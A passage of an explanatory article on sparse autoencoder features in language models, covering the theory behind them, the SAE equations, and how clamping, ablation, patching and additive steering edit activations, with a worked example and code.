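# Using Sparse Autoencoder Features to Intervene on a Language Model's Activations

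## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts called features that people can inspect one at a time. Each feature has an activation level, which measures how strongly the feature is present at some point in a text, and a direction, which is a list of numbers in the same space as the model's internal state. Researchers use activation levels to interpret the model's internal state. They can also change that state by using a feature's direction to add or remove some of the feature, then observe what the model produces. SAEs come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks.

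### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

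*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers connect in a way that most later work assumes. Every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which contains hundreds of numbers in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes it convenient to intervene, because adding a vector by hand is the same kind of operation the layers perform.

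The individual numbers in the residual stream probably have no particular meaning, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Neurons inside an MLP layer mostly lack a single clear meaning too, although there is more reason to expect one, since each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function and this sets it apart from other directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are poor targets for intervention because turning one up or down would disturb several unrelated things at once.

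### Two assumptions, both disputed

If concepts do not sit in single neurons, they must sit somewhere else, and SAEs rest on two guesses about where.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In the best-known example, which predates transformers, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect concepts to be directions. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of linear maps, and if a concept is a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step.

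The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that a model holds more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with *n*. A network that uses these can represent more concepts, but whenever one concept is active, others look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if each concept is rare. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features occurred all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, with each feature absent from four inputs in five, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was "very unclear" how much of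 this carries over to real networks.

Neither assumption is secure. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are evidence against the strong version, while the weak version is so loose that it is hard to see what would refute it. The evidence also depends on what one counts as a feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the readouts instead distinguished "my stone" from "your stone". The model did represent the board state linearly, but the first readouts used a different description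 of it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that studies need to distinguish.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they appear. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one binary neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

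Both disputes raise the question of whether a model is really built out of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers apply afterwards. The answer matters a great deal for interventions. Bricken and colleagues did not take a side. One reason to doubt that features are really in the model is that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different features. Another is that a broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. The best recent evidence that models are built out of features comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). Peng and colleagues proved from a formal version of the two assumptions that larger SAEs should recover more of one underlying set of features, starting with the most common. They then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70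 percent of the features in the dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. That looks like a stable core, but nearly a third of the features had no such match, and the models were embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector and don't generate text.

### The equations

Researchers had long used dictionary learning, which describes data as a sum of a few entries from a large stock. In the autumn of 2023, two groups argued for using SAEs to do this with language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models from the Pythia family. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of up to 131,072 features on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and closely studied one dictionary of 4,096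 features.

The version below follows Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with lighter notation. Let **x** be an activation with *D* numbers in it, and let the SAE have *F* features, where *F* is usually much larger than *D*. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is the encoder direction of feature *i*, the set of weights with which the SAE reads that feature from the activation, and *b*ᵢ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features:

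$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \cdots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector **x̂** is the rebuilt activation, **b**_dec is a learned constant vector, and **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, a vector of *D* numbers like **x**. If only two features are active at a token, with values 6 and 2, then **x̂** is **b**_dec plus six times the first feature's decoder direction plus twice the second's.

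Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over many activations, and the double bars with a subscript 2 give the length of a vector. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, increases with each feature's activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation level and stretching every decoder direction to match, without changing the reconstruction or which features are active.

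Reading thus uses one vector, **w**ᵢ, and writing uses another, **d**ᵢ. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be the same, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be similar to the direction that defines it. Many later SAEs drop this constraint. For example, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) starts training with the two vectors matched but allows them to become different as training continues.

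Other variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps only the *K* largest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged.

The reconstruction is never exact. The reconstruction error is **x** − **x̂**, the original activation minus the rebuilt one. Researchers usually report its size as a share of the variance in the activations. McDougall and colleagues point out that this share doesn't measure how much the missing part matters to the model, so they also substitute the rebuilt activations into the running model and record how much worse it gets at predicting text. An error that is a small share of the variance can still hurt the model's predictions, because the missing part may carry something that later layers depend on.

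### How large the dictionaries are

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized commercial model. The dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. In a sample of ten million tokens, 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active, so roughly 12 million were in use. In the smallest dictionary, only about 2 percent were never active.

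Newer open releases cover more models and more layers with smaller dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues, at Google, trained SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and used up to about a million features at selected layers. Their suite also includes transcoders, a variant that predicts a model component's output from its input. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released TopK SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, of which 50 or 100 can be active on a token. The team built the suite partly because they thought most work in the field stopped at finding and labeling features.

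### Labels and interventions

Training an SAE produces features that are numbered but not named. To name a feature, researchers collect passages on which it is strongly active and look for what the passages share. Because there are thousands or millions of features, they use a language model to do this. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description from sample passages, then had a model use that description to predict how active the feature would be on other text. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one of their SAEs had scores ranging from −0.11, for a feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a feature that responds mostly to the number 5. McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test, in which the model sorts passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.

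Some labels are accurate. A well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activating passages matched the label, and it rated all the strongly activating ones as close matches.

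Even a perfect score, though, shows only a correlation between the feature and the concept. It doesn't show what the model does with the feature, if anything. A feature that fires on passages about lying might help the model recognise lies, discuss them or tell them, and we can't tell which from the passages alone. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of such features. Cunningham and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their labelling procedure doesn't take changes in the model's output into account.

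A causal intervention tests how a feature affects the model's output. The researcher keeps the text the same, changes the feature's activation partway through the model's run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the output with that of an unedited run. Since the edit is the only difference between the runs, it causes any change in the output. Removing a feature's contribution is called ablation, holding the feature at a chosen value is called clamping, and changing activations to change what the model writes is called steering.

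Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that can be labeled an apostrophe feature from the text that activates it, since most of its activations, and nearly all the strong ones, fall on apostrophes. Ablating it reduced the model's prediction of "s" as the next token more than any other, and "s" is the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. This effect makes sense given the label, although the label doesn't describe it. The effect is also a fairly independent check on the label because, as Bricken and colleagues observe of their own SAE, training uses only the activations and never a feature's effects on the model's output. Nothing in the procedure therefore guarantees that the effects will agree with the label.

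What a feature fires for does not always match what happens when it is edited. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, lists among the drawbacks of superposition that a single edit may affect several features at once. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a test in which the true features were available for comparison. It found that an SAE feature that never fires for a concept can still steer the model toward that concept with high specificity, so a search by label would miss it.

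## How is a feature written back into the model's activations?

An SAE works on a copy of the language model's activation **x**, so running it doesn't change the model's output. No layer of the model uses the SAE's feature activations, so changing one has no effect until the decoder is used to convert that change into a change in **x**. Most of the steps in the full procedure cancel, leaving one multiplication and one addition.

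### Six steps

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with a procedure that several later studies copy. For every input, and at every token position, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model up to the layer that the SAE covers, and record the activation **x**.
2. Encode **x** into feature activations, decode these into the rebuilt activation **x̂**, and store the reconstruction error **e** = **x** − **x̂**.
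3. Set the activation of feature *i* to a chosen value *c*, and leave all the other feature activations alone.
4. Decode the changed list, which gives a new vector **x̂**′.
5. Add the stored error, so that the edited activation is **x**′ = **x̂**′ + **e**.
6. Put **x**′ in the place of **x** and let the remaining layers run.

Templeton and colleagues set *c* for the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The next section covers how large *c* should be.

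When the model generates text, the steps repeat for each new token. An edit at one layer affects only later layers, so within a single forward pass it can't change the SAE's input at the edited layer, even for later tokens. During generation, it can change that input indirectly, because the edited model generates different tokens, which become part of its input.

Studies differ in which token positions they edit. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow Templeton and colleagues in editing every position, and they include the marker that opens the sequence. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steer only at the final position but ablate at every position except the first. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, also steers only at the final position. Editing only the final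 position leaves the model's computations at earlier positions unchanged, whereas editing all positions changes what later tokens can draw on through attention. Two studies can therefore use the same feature and value but perform different interventions.

### Why no full decoding is needed

The two decodes in the procedure differ in a single term:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

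$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' = c\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Subtracting the first from the second removes the decoder bias and every feature other than *i*, and leaves (*c* − *f*ᵢ(**x**)) **d**ᵢ. The edited activation is **x̂**′ + **e**, which equals **x** + (**x̂**′ − **x̂**), so

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

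This is exact for any SAE with a linear decoder, including TopK and JumpReLU SAEs as well as the basic kind. The overall quality of the reconstruction therefore doesn't affect the edit. Two SAEs with the same *f*ᵢ and **d**ᵢ produce the same **x**′, even if one reconstructs activations well and the other badly.

The formula also saves computation. Clamping feature *i* requires only its activation, which takes one dot product with the encoder direction in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE. With a TopK SAE, clamping requires the whole encoding because the SAE ranks the features against one another. Several features can be edited at once by adding their separate terms.

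The same expression appears in work outside language models. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) edits robot-control models by adding the difference between two decodes to the original activation, and reduces this to a sum over decoder directions. The steering method for image models in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) also subtracts one decode from another, which cancels the SAE's bias.

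### A worked example

In a simple example, a model's activations have two numbers and its SAE has three features. The decoder directions are **d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (0, 1) and **d**₃ = (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The encoder directions are the same three vectors, the encoder biases are −1.3, −1.6 and −0.46, and the decoder bias is zero.

Let the activation be **x** = (2.1, 1.5). The encoder computes:

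- feature 1: 2.1 − 1.3 = 0.8
- feature 2: 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0
- feature 3: 0.6 × 2.1 + 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.46 = 2.0

The rebuilt activation is 0.8 **d**₁ + 2.0 **d**₃ = (2.0, 1.6), so the error is (0.1, −0.1).

Clamping feature 3 to 5 changes the list to (0.8, 0, 5), which decodes to (3.8, 4.0), and adding the error gives (3.9, 3.9). We get the same result by adding the change in feature 3 directly to the original activations. Feature 3 rises by 3, so the sum is (2.1, 1.5) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.9, 3.9). Ablating feature 3 instead lowers it by 2 and gives (2.1, 1.5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, −0.1).

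### Adding, clamping, ablating and patching

Clamping is one of several common edits. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, describes two basic forms: adding a fixed vector to the activation, and clamping the activation to a value along a fixed direction. For SAE features, the common edits all move **x** along **d**ᵢ and differ only in how far they move it. The table gives this distance for three tokens, where the feature's activation is 0, 2 and 6.

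| Edit | Multiple of **d**ᵢ added | *f*ᵢ = 0 | *f*ᵢ = 2 | *f*ᵢ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed multiple, 3 | 3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 − *f*ᵢ | +5 | +3 | −1 |
| Scale by 2 | (2 − 1) × *f*ᵢ | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| Zero-ablate | −*f*ᵢ | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Mean-ablate, average 0.5 | 0.5 − *f*ᵢ | +0.5 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| Patch in 3.5 from another prompt | 3.5 − *f*ᵢ | +3.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |

Zero-ablation clamps a feature to zero, which is the same as scaling it by zero. Mean-ablation clamps it to its average activation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) takes a separate average for each token position, so the clamp value depends on the position. For a rare feature, the two ablations are almost the same. If a feature is active on one token in a hundred, with an average activation of 4 when it is active, its overall average is 0.04. The choice matters much more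 for a feature that is active most of the time, and mean-ablation adds some of the feature wherever it was absent.

Patching clamps a feature to its activation on a second prompt. Marks and colleagues use pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", after which the model should prefer "is" and "are" respectively. To test a feature, one copies its activation from the plural prompt into the run on the singular prompt, at the matching position, and measures how far the model's preference shifts towards "are". This only makes sense if the positions in the two prompts correspond. If the feature is inactive in the second prompt, patching is the same as zero-ablation.

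Addition and clamping are equivalent when the feature has the same activation at every token the researcher edits. Usually that activation is zero, because features are sparse and any one of them is inactive at most tokens of most texts. Clamping the feature to *c* then means adding *c***d**ᵢ. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) use only addition in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*. They multiply the decoder direction by the feature's highest activation in training and by a coefficient, store the vector, and add it to the residual stream without running the SAE.

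As long as the feature stays within its observed range, an additive edit exceeds the corresponding clamp by at most the feature's maximum activation. At a strength of five times the maximum, addition takes the feature to between five and six times the maximum, while a clamp takes it to exactly five. At low strengths, the two can change the feature in opposite directions. A clamp to half the maximum raises the feature where it was below that level and lowers it where it was above, whereas adding half the maximum always raises it. Duan chose addition for this reason, since suppressing a feature in some contexts and amplifying it in others would make its effect look inconsistent. The two methods also differ in long generations. Once a steered model starts writing about the target concept, the feature tends to become active by itself. An additive edit adds to that activity, while a clamp holds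 the total fixed.

Some papers on steering use "clamping" for a slightly different operation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) replaces the activation's projection on a unit vector **u**, using the same vector to measure the activation and to change it. An SAE clamp measures with the encoder, including its bias. In the worked example, the projection of **x** on **d**₃ is 2.46 but the feature's activation is 2.0, so a projection clamp to 5 adds 2.54 **d**₃, while the SAE clamp adds 3 **d**₃. The two clamps make the same change if the encoder and decoder directions are equal, both have length 1, the encoder bias is zero and the feature is active.

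### Leaving out the reconstruction error

Step 5 is easy to skip. One can decode the changed features and hand the result straight to the next layer, and some published formulas do that. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, encode the activation, note the highest activation that any feature has, multiply it by a steering factor, and add the product to the feature they want to steer. They then decode. As they write the formula, nothing restores the error, so the next layer receives

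$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} + a\,\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{e} + a\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where *a* is the amount they add. This is two edits in one. The first moves the activation along the feature's direction, and the second deletes everything that the SAE failed to rebuild. In the worked example, raising feature 3 by 3 without restoring the error gives (3.8, 4.0) instead of (3.9, 3.9). Raising it by 0, which ought to change nothing, gives (2.0, 1.6) instead of (2.1, 1.5).

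The error there is small, but in real SAEs it often isn't. It accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the six-layer model that Marks and colleagues studied, and up to 35 percent in Claude 3 Sonnet. These percentages understate the length of the error vector, because variance scales with the square of length. An error with 15 percent of the variance is typically about 39 percent as long as the activation's deviation from its average, and one with 35 percent is about 59 percent as long. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted their model and limited how well it could perform.

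An experiment that omits the error should therefore be compared with a run in which the SAE reconstructs the activation but no feature is changed. The robot study includes such a run to measure how faithful its SAE is. Without it, a researcher may mistake damage from the missing error for an effect of the feature. When Arad and colleagues rank features against one another, the error is missing for every feature, so the ranking probably still holds. Their scores are harder to compare with those of a method that leaves the rest of the activation intact, and the omission probably makes SAEs look worse than they are.

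Most of the procedures described here keep the SAE's reconstruction error. Guo and colleagues write steering, zero-ablation and mean-ablation as additions along the decoder direction that leave the error term in place, and Jørgensen and Hansen store the error and add it back explicitly. For image models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) warns that direct decoding may introduce errors in every dimension and mix them with the intended change. Its method therefore keeps the original activation and adds only the contribution from the feature's change, so scaling the feature by 1 leaves the activation unchanged.

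Dropping the error is sometimes reasonable. If someone claims that a set of features accounts for a behaviour, running the model on those features alone is a fair test of the claim, and Marks and colleagues test their own results this way. Keeping the error can also make an ablation incomplete, because part of the concept may sit in what the SAE failed to capture, and ablating the feature leaves that part in place.

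### Reading with one direction, writing with another

The formula for **x**′ adds a multiple of **d**ᵢ to the model's activations. The encoder direction **w**ᵢ appears only in computing the number *f*ᵢ(**x**), which helps determine that multiple. If the multiple is fixed, **w**ᵢ isn't used.

A feature is not written along the direction that detects it, because a good detector has to ignore other features, and this pulls it away from the feature's own direction. Suppose that an activation contains some amount of feature 1, along the decoder direction **d**₁ = (1, 0), and some amount of feature 3, along **d**₃ = (0.6, 0.8). A detector for feature 1 should give 1 for each unit of feature 1 and 0 for each unit of feature 3. The vector (1, −0.75) does this, because 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But it equals about 1.56 **d**₁ − 0.94 **d**₃, so adding it to the activation would raise feature 1 by about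 1.56 units instead of one and lower feature 3 by about 0.94 units.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. They don't expect encoder directions to represent features cleanly, since a detector's weights may reflect more than the signal it detects. The decoder is better suited to writing a feature back, because **d**ᵢ is, by construction, what one unit of the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation.

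However, for many features **d**ᵢ isn't the direction with the most useful effect on the model's output, so choosing features for an intervention is a separate problem. SAEs like those of Cunningham and colleagues force the encoder and decoder directions to be equal, so they read and write each feature along the same direction.

### Why untouched features change

Running the clamped activation (3.9, 3.9) back through the worked example's encoder gives feature values of 2.6, 2.3 and 5.0. Feature 3 has its clamped value, but feature 1 has risen from 0.8 to 2.6 and feature 2 from 0 to 2.3, although only feature 3 was clamped.

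The cause is the overlap between directions. Moving the activation by an amount δ along **d**ⱼ changes the encoder's score for feature *i*, before ReLU, by

$$\delta\;\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

In the example, δ is 3. The dot product of **w**₁ and **d**₃ is 0.6, so the score for feature 1 rises by 1.8, from 0.8 to 2.6. The dot product of **w**₂ and **d**₃ is 0.8, so the score for feature 2 rises by 2.4, from −0.1 to 2.3. Feature 3 rises by 3 because **w**₃ and **d**₃ are the same vector of length 1. In other SAEs, **w**ᵢ · **d**ᵢ can differ from 1, and then even the target feature, if clamped to 5, won't equal 5 when the SAE encodes the result again.

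Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, use "cross-talk" to mean the influence of one feature on another's score. They stress that cross-talk can differ by direction, because **w**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ and **w**ⱼ · **d**ᵢ need not be equal. If feature 1 had the encoder direction (1, −0.75) from above, clamping feature 3 would not change feature 1's score, but raising feature 1 would still raise feature 3's score. When the encoder and decoder directions are equal, as in the original example, cross-talk is the same both ways.

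Cross-talk was also present before the edit, but the encoder could compensate for it. Costa and Tolooshams derive a balance that an SAE's encoder must satisfy, in which its bias can offset the cross-talk that a feature usually receives. In the example, the score of feature 1 before the edit is the sum of 0.8 from the feature itself, 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 of cross-talk from feature 3, 0.1 from the reconstruction error, and −1.3 from the bias. The last three add up to zero, so the encoder correctly gets 0.8. After the clamp, the cross-talk rises to 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 but the bias is still −1.3, which adds 1.8 to the activity of feature 1.

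Ablation has the opposite effect. Encoding (0.9, −0.1) gives zero for all three features. This is intended for feature 3, but feature 1 is zero even though 0.8 **d**₁ is still in the activation, because the bias still subtracts cross-talk that is no longer there.

Whether the edit changed features 1 and 2 depends on which description of the vector (3.9, 3.9) is used. The researcher wrote (0.8, 0, 5) plus the old error, while the encoder now outputs (2.6, 2.3, 5.0). The encoder's list is a bad description because it decodes to (5.6, 6.3), which misses the actual vector by about 2.9, compared with an error of about 0.14 before the edit. The encoder's readings of an edited activation deserve some suspicion, particularly after a large edit.

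The overlap also matters outside the SAE, because later layers read the residual stream with their own weights, not the encoder's. Any neuron that reads along (1, 0) now gets 3.9 instead of 2.1, whatever caused the increase. Duan uses the same reasoning to predict side effects. For a small edit, the change in a later feature is approximately the size of the edit times the dot product of **d**ᵢ with that feature's gradient (the direction to which it is most sensitive). A decoder direction with many close neighbours is therefore more likely to disturb other features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a benefit of such crowding. If the neighbours promote the same behaviour as the target, a weaker edit is enough to produce it.

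Training gives only limited protection against this. For a simplified SAE with no bias and identical encoder and decoder directions of length 1, Costa and Tolooshams show that training pushes features towards being perpendicular only if they are active together. Their experiments on a small Pythia model fit this, with constrained SAEs selectively reducing the overlap among features that occur together. Training doesn't discourage heavy overlap between two features that never occur together, because the overlap has no effect unless both are active. The overlap can matter during steering, which switches a feature on in texts where it would have been inactive, alongside features it may never have accompanied in training.

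### Units, signs and scales

The value *c* means little without the SAE's conventions, and a mistake here can make an edit several times too strong or too weak.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe SAEs whose decoder directions have lengths learned in training, so the lengths need not be 1. A longer direction can compensate for a smaller *f*ᵢ, so raw *f*ᵢ values aren't comparable between features. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore defines a feature's activation as *f*ᵢ times the length of **d**ᵢ. To simplify later analysis, they multiply the encoder direction and encoder bias by that length and divide the decoder direction by it, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

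Suppose feature 3 in the example had the decoder direction (1.2, 1.6), with length 2, and a raw activation of 1.0. It would contribute the same vector as before, but clamping the raw activation to 5 would add 4 × (1.2, 1.6) = (4.8, 6.4) instead of (1.8, 2.4). Clamping it to 2.5 would make the same change as the earlier clamp. Decoder lengths also matter in TopK SAEs, because the features with the largest raw activations may not contribute the most. The SAEs of *Llama Scope* (2024) account for decoder length when they select the top *K*.

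If the strength is expressed as a multiple of the feature's highest activation, the edit doesn't depend on how the feature is scaled, because rescaling changes the maximum and the length of the decoder direction by inverse factors and leaves their product the same. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) instead scales the decoder direction to length 1 and adds *c* times the result, so *c* is the distance the edit moves the activation. The size of the edit relative to the activation still varies by token. In the Qwen model that the paper steers, activations have an average length of 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the generated text, so an edit of length 1,000 is 63 percent as long as a typical activation in the prompt and 119 percent as long as one in the answer.

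Activation scaling is a separate matter. Anthropic multiplies all activations by one constant before training, chosen so that their average length equals the square root of the number of dimensions. This lets the same sparsity penalty mean the same thing for models of different sizes. The SAE then works with *s***x**, where *s* is the constant, and its decoder directions live in the scaled space. An edit of δ**d**ᵢ has to be divided by *s* before it goes back into the model:

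$$\mathbf{x}' = \tfrac{1}{s}\left(s\,\mathbf{x} + \delta\,\mathbf{d}_i\right) = \mathbf{x} + \frac{\delta}{s}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

If a model has 4,096 dimensions and its activations have an average length of 16, the target length is 64 and *s* is 4. A change of 3 in the SAE's units is then a change of 0.75 in the model's. Without dividing by *s*, the edit would be four times too strong. Scaling is optional in public tools, so it varies from one SAE to the next. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a tutorial for the SAELens library, sets it in the training configuration, along with a switch that applies the decoder bias to the input before encoding. That switch affects the SAE's input but not how a given change is written back.

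*c* can be negative, even though the encoder never outputs a negative activation. Templeton and colleagues note that a negative clamp results in a negative multiple of the feature's direction. In the example, clamping feature 3 to −2 takes the activation to (−0.3, −1.7). Ablation takes it only to (0.9, −0.1), but the encoder outputs zero for feature 3 in both cases.

Training never produces negative feature activations, so it gives them no meaning, and researchers have to test whether they represent the opposite of a concept. The results are sometimes sensible. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on errors in code. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. When they clamped a feature for dialogue and assistants to −2 times its maximum and asked the model who it was,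 it said it was a person. Zhang and colleagues used coefficients from −5 to 5 on features for personality traits, and found that a single feature could often push the model towards either end of a trait, such as extraversion and introversion, even though the feature was mainly active on text from one end.

### In code, and at other places in the model

The function below performs all the edits described so far. It runs at each chosen token position, after the model computes the activation `x` and before the next layer uses it.

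```
def edit(x, i, kind, value):
    # s: the scaling constant from SAE training (1 if there was none)
    if kind == "add":
        delta = value
    else:
        f_i = encode(s * x)[i]
        if kind == "clamp":
            delta = value - f_i
        if kind == "scale":
            delta = (value - 1) * f_i
    return x + (delta / s) * d[i]
```

Clamping a feature to a `value` of 0 is zero-ablation, clamping it to its average activation is mean-ablation, and clamping it to its activation on another prompt is patching. The function doesn't compute the reconstruction error because that error stays in `x`.

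So far the SAE has been on the residual stream. Marks and colleagues also trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and *Llama Scope* covers these places in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The code stays the same, but `x` is now the vector that one component is about to add to the stream. If the stream holds **r** and the MLP outputs **m**, the edit turns **r** + **m** into

$$\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{m} + \bigl(c - f_i(\mathbf{m})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

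assuming that the model adds the output without rescaling it. The stream still moves along the decoder direction. What differs is the meaning of *f*ᵢ, which now measures only what this one component contributes. Suppose that earlier layers have already put 3 units of some direction into the stream and the MLP adds 2 more. Ablating the feature at the MLP's output removes the 2 and leaves the 3. Ablating a matching feature in the residual stream after that layer removes all 5. Component SAEs are therefore suited to asking what a particular layer does, and residual-stream SAEs to removing a concept from everything that the model has computed up to that point. In either case a later layer may write the concept in again.

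The reconstruction error also matters less when the SAE is applied to a component's output rather than to the residual stream. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors of their attention and MLP SAEs disrupted the model less than removing those of their residual stream SAEs. This is unsurprising, because changing a component's output leaves the rest of the stream at that point unchanged.

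Two other setups need more care. If the SAE is trained on the neurons inside an MLP layer, as in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, its decoder directions have one number per neuron, and an edit reaches the residual stream only after the layer's output matrix transforms it. With a transcoder, `encode` must receive the component's input, while the edit changes the component's output.

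## How strong should the edit be, and what else does it change?

A feature can be written back at any strength, but only a limited range is useful. A very weak edit doesn't change the model's text, and a very strong one makes it incoherent, often repeating one word endlessly. Edits in between produce the intended behaviour, usually along with unintended changes called off-target effects, which are sometimes larger than the intended effect.

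### Why the effect rises and then collapses

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, developed a theory of this pattern for difference-of-means vectors. Such a vector is the average activation on examples that contain a concept minus the average on examples that don't. It is added to the model's activations in the same way as an SAE direction, though it doesn't come from an SAE.

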